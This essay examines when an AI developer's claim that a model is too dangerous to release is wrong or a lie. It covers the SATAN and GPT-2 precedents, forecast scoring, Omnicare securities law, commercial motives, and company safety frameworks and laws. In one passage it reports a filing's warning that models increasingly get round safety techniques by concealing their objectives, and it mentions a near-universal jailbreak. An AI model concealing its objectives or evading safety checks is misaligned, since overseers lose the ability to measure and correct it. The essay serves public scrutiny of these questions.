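People also judge a warning by what happened after similar warnings. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, an essay sponsored by a free-speech group, compares Mythos Preview with SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a program that caused a panic in 1995. Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema wrote it to help network administrators find well-known weaknesses. *What SATAN Is* (1995), posted a month before the program's release, explained that SATAN reported problems without exploiting them and came with advice on fixing them.

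*Before Mythos There Was SATAN* (Maier, 2026) recounts the reaction to the release of the program SATAN. One analyst compared the release to posting automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses. Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, predicted that the internet would soon be "completely wrecked". Farmer expected "serious damage to some people" but thought that network administrators would finally make repairs if they could see what attackers saw. He and Venema released the program on 5 April. People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, and the internet kept working.

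The first verdict came on 7 April, when Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked on a security mailing list that the internet had survived another "mega hype negative story". The internet did survive, but two days without a disaster were hardly evidence that it would. With the probabilities in the earlier example, and attacks equally likely on any day, they would lower the chance of danger from 50% to 49.8%.

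The warnings about SATAN could also have prevented the predicted damage. The CERT Coordination Center, which helped organisations deal with internet security problems, examined a test version and published an advisory, so administrators had a chance to prepare. But when Farmer used SATAN to survey the internet in 1996, he found thousands of sites that still hadn't fixed their weaknesses. If preparation had prevented the damage, he should have found far fewer. Parker's prediction was probably just wrong. Farmer's milder one is harder to judge, because he did not say how much damage he expected or how anyone would know that SATAN had caused it.

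How much this counts against the warning about Mythos Preview depends on how similar the two tools are. Maier thinks the reactions were alike but the tools were not. SATAN checked a list of known weaknesses, while Mythos Preview could find new ones and write exploits for them. Anthropic could also switch off access, which Farmer and Venema could not do once people had downloaded their program. But both tools help whoever uses them first, and defenders had good reasons to want both.

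How often past warnings seem to have been false depends largely on which cases are chosen. People remember SATAN and GPT-2 partly because the alarm was loud and little happened, so judging from these two makes such warnings seem usually false. A collection of famous panics can't show how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that were right. A fairer record would include every case that fits a rule set in advance, for example every security tool that a major newspaper called dangerous before its release.

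Two cases would be weak evidence even if they were typical. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success by adding one success and one failure to the record. If both of two earlier warnings were false, the rule gives the next one a 25% chance of being right. If all ten of ten were false, the chance is 8%. Whether a warning counts as false also depends on when it is judged. The misuses that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did arrive years later, with better models.

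### Good decisions, bad outcomes and forecasts

Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether a single decision was good. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 2% chance of causing a major attack, and the benefits easily justify this risk. If the attack happens, the developer was unlucky, but its decision may still have been right. A developer that releases a model with a 50% chance of killing millions has made a terrible decision even if nobody is hurt. To judge either decision fairly, people need to know what the developer believed at the time and what it could have found out.

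Developers and critics can record how likely they think harm is by making forecasts with a date and a probability. Statisticians often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer gives a 60% chance of a major attack within six months of a model's release and a critic gives 10%. If there is no attack, the developer scores 0.36 and the critic 0.01. If there is one, the developer scores 0.16 and the critic 0.81. Either could be lucky once, but over dozens of forecasts the one with better judgement will usually have the lower average. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so they can't expect to gain by exaggerating.

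Parry and colleagues collected forecasts like this before Active Site announced its results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Professional virologists gave the highest median forecast, 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting gave a median of 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but nearly everyone overestimated how much AI would help. After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

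A forecast about what would happen after a release can't be scored if the release never happens. But a developer that withholds a model can still make forecasts that can be checked later. It could predict what share of the software flaws the model reports will be confirmed by other programmers by a given date, when a rival model will match its score on a named test, and how much harm will follow that rival's release. If these predictions prove inaccurate, there is less reason to trust the developer's forecast about the model it withheld.

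### What a developer could publish

A developer that wants other people to be able to test its claim of danger could publish:

- the version of the model, the safeguards, the kind of access and the dates that the claim covers
- the tests it ran, including the number of attempts, the tools, the time allowed and the failures
- results for models already on sale, given the same budget
- how often its tests raise false alarms, and how large an effect they could miss
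- which outsiders tested the model, which version they had and whether they were free to publish
- hashes of any secret findings, with the total number and a date for revealing them
- the probability of a specified harm by a specified date, with and without release
- the most risk it would accept, and what evidence would change its decision.

A developer should withhold details that would help an attacker, such as working exploits for unpatched flaws, instructions for making a dangerous virus, or a jailbreak that still works. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests for the same reason. This doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the error rates or the forecasts, which would be of little use to an attacker. Gupta and colleagues published their scoring rules, the size of each group and the results for each kind of weapon, but not the attack plans. A developer can show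 the dangerous details to an outside tester and publish a hash of the file, so that the tester can later confirm that nobody has changed it.

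## When is a wrong claim of danger a lie?

If a developer withholds a model as too dangerous, and later evidence shows that the model could have done little harm, the developer's claim was wrong. Whether the claim was also a lie depends on what the people who made it believed at the time, which no test of the model can reveal.

### What counts as a lie?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement can still be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner thinks his comrade is staying with cousins but tells the guards he is in the cemetery, and they find him there. By this definition, the prisoner lied. A politician who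 says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction isn't lying if they believe it, even if the weapons don't exist.

*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers no longer think a liar has to intend to deceive anyone. On their view, a frightened witness can lie by denying that he saw a crime, even if everyone in the courtroom knows he saw it. This dispute hardly matters for AI companies, which want people to believe their announcements. Whether someone can lie by omission matters more. On the usual definition they can't, but some researchers count any deliberate withholding of information as lying if its purpose is to deceive.

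A company has no beliefs apart from those of its staff, so an accusation of lying has to be about particular people. If a tester invents a result and a press officer repeats it in good faith, only the tester has lied.

A claim of danger can be wrong or misleading in several ways:

| | What the speaker believes | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model is no more dangerous than those on sale | Yes |
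| Honest error | The model is dangerous, because the tests were misleading | No |
| Overstatement | The danger is real but smaller than the words suggest | Yes, if the speaker wants people to take the words literally |
| Misleading truth | Every sentence is true, but listeners will draw a false conclusion | Not on the usual definition |
| Self-deception | The model is dangerous, because the speaker wants it to be | No |
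| Indifference | Nothing either way | Not on the usual definition |

The encyclopedia has an example of a misleading truth. John asks his girlfriend, Mary, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before. A developer could do the same by announcing how many working exploits its model had written and leaving out that nearly all of them used the same two flaws. (Anthropic did report this about Claude Mythos Preview.)

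In his essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, Harry Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A marketing team that chose the most frightening description of a model without asking the testers whether it was accurate would be bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. He thought bullshit did more damage to respect for the truth than lying did.

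Self-deception may be the hardest of these to recognise from outside. People who have spent a year building a model may want it to be historic and count every doubtful result as a success. They would believe what they said, but they would be treating their wishes as evidence, which Heather Douglas warned against in her work on values in science.

A company can also lie about why it is withholding a model. If it held back a large model because it didn't have enough computers to serve it to everyone, but said the reason was safety, it would be lying even if the model was dangerous.

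### How American law treats mistaken opinions

American courts have had to decide when a mistaken opinion counts as a false statement, because investors sue over opinions that turn out to be wrong. The leading case involved Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. A company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks before it sells shares to the public. Omnicare wrote in its statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares sued the company.

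Midpage's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015) reports that the trial judge dismissed the case because the funds had not shown that Omnicare knew its contracts were illegal. An appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that it could be enough for the opinion to be wrong. In March 2015 the Supreme Court rejected that view. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that a pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves incorrect.

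An opinion can still make the company liable if the company does not genuinely hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it leaves out important facts about its basis (Haynes Boone, *Omnicare*, 2015). In the first two cases, the investor has to prove the insincerity or the falsehood, as Lowenthal, Silverman and Gerber stress in *Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability for Statements of Opinion* (2015).

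Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the main opinion, gave examples of misleading omissions. An investor who reads that a company believes its conduct is lawful will assume the company has looked into the matter. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew that the government took the opposite view, the statement could mislead even though the company believed it. But companies don't have to mention every fact that points the other way. If six senior lawyers had approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, leaving out the doubts would not necessarily make the company's statement misleading.

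The same rules work well for claims of danger. Suppose a developer writes, "We believe this model is too dangerous to release because it found 2,000 serious flaws in widely used software." If its staff believe this and the number is right, the statement follows the rules even if no attack ever happens. If the number was 200, the statement is false on that point. If the developer never compared the model with those already on sale, or did so and found no difference, it has left that out, and most readers would have assumed that it had found one.

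Only the insincere opinion is clearly a lie. The false number could be an honest mistake, and omissions are not lies under the usual definition. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applied to Omnicare, a company can be liable even if nobody meant to mislead anyone.

Another case, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), shows that a factual claim remains factual when the speaker adds "in my opinion". Milkovich coached a high-school wrestling team in Ohio that got into a brawl at a match. A newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been there knew Milkovich had lied about it under oath. Milkovich sued for defamation, and the newspaper argued that the column was opinion. The Supreme Court refused to give opinions blanket protection. It reasoned that someone who says "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones lied, and a court can examine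 whether Jones did.

A developer that calls its own model dangerous defames nobody, so *Milkovich* would rarely apply directly, but its reasoning applies to each part of a claim of danger. "In our opinion, this model is too dangerous" implies that the developer has found something worrying, and that may be false, whereas a bare statement that a 1% risk of disaster is too high implies no such finding. A critic who says that a company is lying is also making a factual claim, about what its staff believed, and needs evidence for it.

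### Has anyone sued over a claim of danger?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator seems to have treated a company's claim that its model was too dangerous to release as false or misleading. The actions so far concern other kinds of statements.

Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) describes a growing number of class actions in which investors allege that companies made false or misleading statements about AI. Typically, they complain that a company's technology or results did not live up to its description. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a class action filed in June, accuses Anthropic of deceptive marketing, but the case is about its Claude Max subscription plans.

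The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, went further in October 2026, when it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems, so the agency seems more likely to be investigating whether the companies took too little care than whether they raised too much alarm. But the marketing documents could contain evidence of either.

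Anthropic's legal position changed that autumn, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and its shares began trading on 19 November. Section 11 covers what is in that filing, but not the April announcement of Mythos Preview unless the filing repeats it. Blog posts and interviews fall under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires an investor to show that the speaker meant to mislead or was reckless. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016) described courts struggling with whether the *Omnicare* standard also applied to section 10(b) claims. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, held that it did.

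The filing contains claims of danger. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and reports that about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages cover risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of the risk section as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic could easily defend the warning about humanity as sincere, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

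The law mostly punishes companies for leaving risks out, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make these warnings especially trustworthy. An investor who loses money can complain that the company hid a danger, but will find it much harder to complain that it described too many. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include more warnings. An investor could more plausibly complain that a company had exaggerated what its model could do, and that this had pushed up the share price.

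### The charge that danger sells

Critics of the warning about Mythos Preview have suggested three ways in which Anthropic could have gained from it.

The motive for lying that critics most often suggest is publicity. Daniel Stenberg put most of the excitement about the model down to marketing, and Bruce Schneier and Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had published too little of the evidence. An honest but overexcited company could also deserve these complaints. Rivals also have an obvious interest in playing down such warnings. Yann LeCun, for example, worked at Facebook when he made fun of OpenAI's caution about GPT-2.

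A warning might also help a company raise money from investors. John Thickstun argued that investors hear OpenAI's warnings as claims about how powerful its models are, and the same could be true of Anthropic's. Three days after the April announcement, Fortune (2026) called it an unusual stance for a company valued at around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, but "one that could pay off in the long run". On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It released Claude Fable 5 eight days later, and the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* connected the release with the coming share sale. By the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).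 That was more than four times its April valuation, but its sales had also grown very quickly, and nobody has shown how much of the rise, if any, was due to the warning.

Restricting the model may also have helped Anthropic win important customers. Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest companies early access and free use, which their smaller competitors didn't get. Letting banks and software makers try a model early and for free is a good way to start selling AI to them.

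### How good are the replies?

Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling the model to everyone, as its defenders point out, but the amount may have been small compared with what the company stood to gain from the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Nine weeks of that quarter would have brought in about $8 billion. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have added 5% to that, Anthropic gave up about $400 million. If the warning raised the company's value by 1%, its owners gained $3.8 billion. The 5% and 1% are invented for illustration. So the lost revenue doesn't show that the warning was sincere, unless the warning had almost no effect on investors.

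Outside confirmation is a better reply to the charge that Anthropic made the danger up. The UK AI Security Institute and ExploitBench found that the model could do things almost no other model could. But they did not confirm that releasing it would cause serious harm, or that Anthropic's executives thought so.

The most direct evidence of sincerity comes from people who lose something by speaking. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and criticised the company's safety practices, the Associated Press reports. By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models were too unsafe to release, Madison Mills reported. These people mostly think the companies worry too little. If the marketing department had invented the danger, it would be strange for so many technical staff to believe it and for some to quit over it. An executive could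 still be exaggerating for other reasons, even if the staff are sincere.

The marketing charge is also hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot", because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If talk of danger attracted investors, Anthropic would naturally put it in the document written to sell them shares. Nolan and Mills found the same document extraordinarily alarming, but they compared it with other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Both comparisons seem fair. They suggest that Anthropic's lawyers and bankers saw the danger as something to disclose to investors, not as the main selling point.

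### What a motive shows

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give a warning less weight. Suppose that one in five models of a certain kind is dangerous. An independent tester warns about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A developer that benefits from alarm warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 45% of the harmless ones. After a warning from the tester, the chance that the model is dangerous is

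(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 67%

The same calculation for the developer's warning gives 0.18 / 0.54, or 33%. That is half the figure for the tester's warning, but still well above the original 20%. The developer's warning is therefore evidence of danger even though the developer has something to gain, but it deserves less trust than the tester's.

The calculation doesn't require anyone to lie. The developer's false warnings could come from staff who deceive themselves, or from honest testers whose managers only publicise the frightening results. The motive makes the warning weaker evidence of danger in these cases as well as when the developer is lying, so readers can't use it to work out which one happened. Nearly every AI company has a motive to impress investors, whether or not its warnings are sincere, so finding that motive in one company is very weak evidence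 that it is lying.

A company can also have a motive not to call its model dangerous, because the warning may invite regulation. Officials' fear of models at the level of Mythos contributed to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Anthropic may not have foreseen the shutdown in April, but it knew that calling its own product dangerous carried some risk.

To show that a company lied, critics would need evidence of what its staff believed. Three kinds would be especially convincing:

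- **Internal documents.** An executive might write that the model is no worse than the ones on sale but that the warning will help to raise money.
- **Contrary private forecasts.** The safety team might put the chance of a major attack at one in 100,000, and the executives might accept this figure while telling the public to expect one.
- **Concealed results.** The company might run a comparison, find that its model adds nothing to what attackers already have, and leave that out of its report.

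Even then, there might be an innocent explanation. The email could come from someone who had no part in the decision, like the junior lawyer in Kagan's example. The forecast could be out of date, or the company could have withheld a result because publishing it would help attackers. Investigators would want to know who had seen the evidence, and when.

Vague warnings are especially hard to expose as lies. Anthropic wrote that the consequences of such models spreading "could be severe". Someone could honestly say this whether they think the chance of severe consequences is 1% or 50%. A public forecast can clearly conflict with one in the company's files only if it gives a number and a date.

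A company's actions and its statements to different audiences can also help show whether it believes its own warning. If it says that a model would be a powerful weapon in the wrong hands and then leaves the weights on a poorly protected server, either it doesn't believe the warning or it is very careless. If it tells legislators that a risk is grave and insurers that the same risk is negligible, it is misleading at least one of them.

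### Did OpenAI or Anthropic lie?

The *Omnicare* rules are a useful test of OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2, though they did not legally apply because OpenAI wasn't selling shares to the public. There is no good evidence that OpenAI was insincere. It said it was unsure about the decision, spent nine months studying the model, and later criticised itself for being too cautious, which would be odd if it had invented the worry. The facts in the announcement were accurate and included some of the model's failures.

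OpenAI's omissions are more of a problem, because a reader of its list of misuses might have assumed that somebody had tried each of them. Jack Clark later conceded that the company had not done enough experiments to justify the whole list. A company that says its contracts are legal may mislead people in the same way if it hasn't consulted a lawyer. But OpenAI had said only that it could "imagine" these misuses, which gave careful readers a reason not to assume much. Its warning had too little evidence behind it, but it wasn't a lie. Most of the exaggeration was in the headlines, and a journalist's overstatement of OpenAI's claim isn't a lie by OpenAI.

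Anthropic had much more evidence for its claim about Mythos Preview, so it made many more factual statements that could be false. The one most open to doubt is that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Reviewers later confirmed that most of the findings they checked were real, but the developers of the affected programs rated far fewer of them as high or critical in severity than the model had. If the same is true of the rest, the statement exaggerated how serious the flaws were. It was a lie only if its writers knew this in April. At that time, human reviewers had agreed with most of the severity ratings they had checked, so the writers had a reason to believe the statement.

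Anthropic weakened its own case by reporting that outsiders had tested an earlier version of the model, that the Firefox test had left out the browser's sandbox, and that it considered catastrophic risks low. A company trying to deceive people would probably have withheld at least some of this. But Anthropic published no comparison with ordinary security tools or with cheap models given the same budget. If it never made one, readers may have overestimated how thorough its tests were. Hiding an unfavourable comparison would be strong evidence of deception, but nothing public shows that Anthropic did this.

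The public evidence doesn't support the charge of lying in either case, but the verdict on Anthropic depends more on documents that outsiders haven't seen. The FTC may be the first outside body to read some of them.

### When a company calls a risky model safe

A company can also mislead people by saying that a dangerous model is safe. This has attracted much more legal attention, probably because people who trust the assurance may get hurt. In October 2026 a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi reports. As with an exaggerated warning, OpenAI's staff did not lie if they believed what they said, but consumer protection laws often allow penalties for misleading statements without proof of intent to deceive.

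In one case involving driverless cars, evidence of deception did come out. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew about the dragging from a video, but the company left it out of a report to federal regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The difference between what employees knew and what the company reported proved the deception. The accident alone could not have proved it, since a company that is completely honest about its cars can still have an accident.

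Investors also sued over what General Motors and Cruise had said about the cars. A court allowed a narrower version of the suit to go ahead, and Law360 (2026) includes it in a review of important AI-related securities suits of 2025.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it implied that the model was safe enough for the public. It also disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had praised its safeguards without disclosing this, its opinion could have been misleading even if honestly held.

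Future assurances may be harder to make honestly. In its registration statement, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". An executive who knew this and told customers without qualification that tests had shown a new model to be safe could mislead them even while believing the claim. A company might not need to mention the doubts of one worried engineer, who is like the junior lawyer in Kagan's example. But if most of the people who tested a model thought it unsafe, a company that called it safe without mentioning their view could well be misleading people.

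## Can a threshold or a law replace the judgement?

Developers write safety frameworks partly to decide how much danger is too much before a model is finished. A developer that waits until then has to decide when it has the most to lose by withholding the model. In a framework, developers name a dangerous capability, set a threshold for it, and describe the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs. If the threshold is clear, testers only have to find out whether the finished model is past it.

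### Three frameworks and one danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set a threshold for models that help people without great resources or expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version that took effect in July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025). Someone has to judge whether the words in bold apply.

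| | The model crosses the threshold if | The developer should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | it can **significantly** help people with **basic** technical backgrounds make and use weapons with **serious potential** for catastrophic damage | a **strong** argument that users and thieves will not become **significantly** more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI | it gives novices **meaningful** help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | safeguards that **sufficiently** minimise the risk of severe harm |
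| Google DeepMind | it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a **severe** scale | a case that the remaining risk is **acceptable** |

Some of these words have definitions. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI doesn't put a number on "sufficiently". It could mean safeguards that leave a one-in-a-million chance of such a harm, or a one-in-a-thousand chance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

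Test results don't remove the need for judgement. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the best estimate was that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. Two companies could disagree about whether that is significant help without either misreading its own framework.

Anthropic deliberately made its policy less specific. In 2024 it dropped several numerical rules for running its tests because research kept making them outdated. It now recommends that developers make a convincing argument for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls, and it concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument.

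Exact rules have the advantage that everybody can see when a company breaks them. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a round of tests every three months. The policy's web page still includes the company's 2024 admission that it finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

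### Astra crossed a line, and Mythos Preview had none to cross

OpenAI's framework includes thresholds for hacking, the higher of which is called Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. By 1 September, after more tests, the company believed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

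Here the framework did much of what its supporters hope for. OpenAI had decided more than sixteen months earlier that a model at this level would need stronger safeguards, and the company's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had extended that requirement to cover the time while the model was still in development.

Someone still had to judge what "many" and "well-protected" meant, whether failing to rule out the capability was enough reason to act, and how strong the new safeguards had to be. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

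The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in positions of trust, and AI that automates research. None covers hacking, so the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

Even a hacking threshold would probably not have forced Anthropic to act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

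Anthropic now promises to delay a model for safety only when it has a significant lead over every competitor, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe. Both promises apply only to models past the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it. Any other delay is optional. On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and five days later it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

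The case shows that the lack of a rule against releasing a model is poor evidence that the model is safe. To its credit, Anthropic found a danger that its rules did not cover and acted on it. But if no rule requires a company to withhold such a model, it can release the next one without violating its policy. On 2 December, eight months after the Mythos decision, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current, and that version had no threshold for hacking.

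Anthropic made another such decision at the end of November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company delayed its next release to build better protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He gave a date for reviewing the delay, but whether it is extended depends on Anthropic's own judgement of its progress.

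### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks more exact. A company reaches it if AI could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If computing power and the efficiency of AI training each triple in a normal year, the total improvement is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year would have to bring an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

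Anthropic applied this test to Mythos Preview and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the start of the faster trend. Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the gains to causes other than AI's help with research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

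Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. That doesn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power and time for experiments to run. If the rate of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power *e*, fourfold productivity speeds progress up by a factor of 4^*e*, which is less than 2 only if *e* is below 0.5. Nobody knows *e* precisely, so the estimated productivity gain could mean a speedup of more or less than twofold.

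*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents in which Anthropic reached different conclusions about the same threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that the model had met the threshold. In an amendment to its share prospectus, filed the next day, it had determined that the company had met it, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes.

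It matters whether the company or one of its models has passed the threshold. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold and leaves out important information. The policy does not explain what happens if the company has passed the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than once in 2026 and admits in the policy that the idea behind it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

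### Did Anthropic break its own publishing rule?

Even a rule about paperwork can need interpretation. When Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this was probably too late, because some of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

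One reader replied that a model is publicly deployed only when members of the public can use it, and they never could use Mythos Preview. Others pointed to the system card, where Anthropic cites the publishing rule in explaining the 7 April release to roughly 50 organisations. If that release triggered the rule, it is hard to see why an earlier release to some of the same organisations did not. Anthropic can consistently say that neither release was public, but then the rule never required it to publish anything about Mythos Preview when it gave outsiders access.

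For models that only staff use, a separate rule requires Anthropic to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion came out. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for it. Anthropic had also rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people can disagree about whether the added risk is significant. The post leaves this second charge open.

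The first charge seems reasonable but not proven, since it depends on a word Anthropic never defined. The delay probably did little harm by itself. The critic was more worried that a company unable to follow its own checklist might handle harder decisions badly. Anthropic has since revised the rule, but the July version still doesn't define public deployment or say how soon the company must assess a model its staff are using.

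### What the laws require

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own frameworks whenever they like, but not a law. Both now keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

The EU's AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Under the code, a company has to define measurable levels of risk, decide with a safety margin whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are. Otherwise it has to restrict the model, withdraw it or make it safer. Hacking is one of the four risks that every signatory must consider, so the code covers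 the gap in Anthropic's own policy. A company that privately judged the hacking risk of a general release unacceptable could not go through with it and still comply. But each company writes and applies its own criteria for what is acceptable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no such rule against proceeding. Large developers must publish a framework with the thresholds they use and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only certain causes, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs a model through a break-in might therefore fall outside the definition, although such criminals were a large part of Anthropic's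 concern in April.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a company that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it. A prosecutor would have to show that the statement was unreasonable or not made in good faith.

New York came closest to a direct legal limit. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended version is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

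| | What goes on record | Does it forbid some releases? | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk criteria and assessments, sent to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable | What is acceptable, and how large the safety margin is |
| California's SB 53 | A public framework, a public report on each new model, and serious incidents | No | Its thresholds, and whether its safeguards are adequate |
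| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports | No longer | Much the same as in California |

The ban would have let a court overrule a developer, but it would not have specified how much risk was unreasonable.

### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers use perplexity, which leaves much less room for interpretation, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

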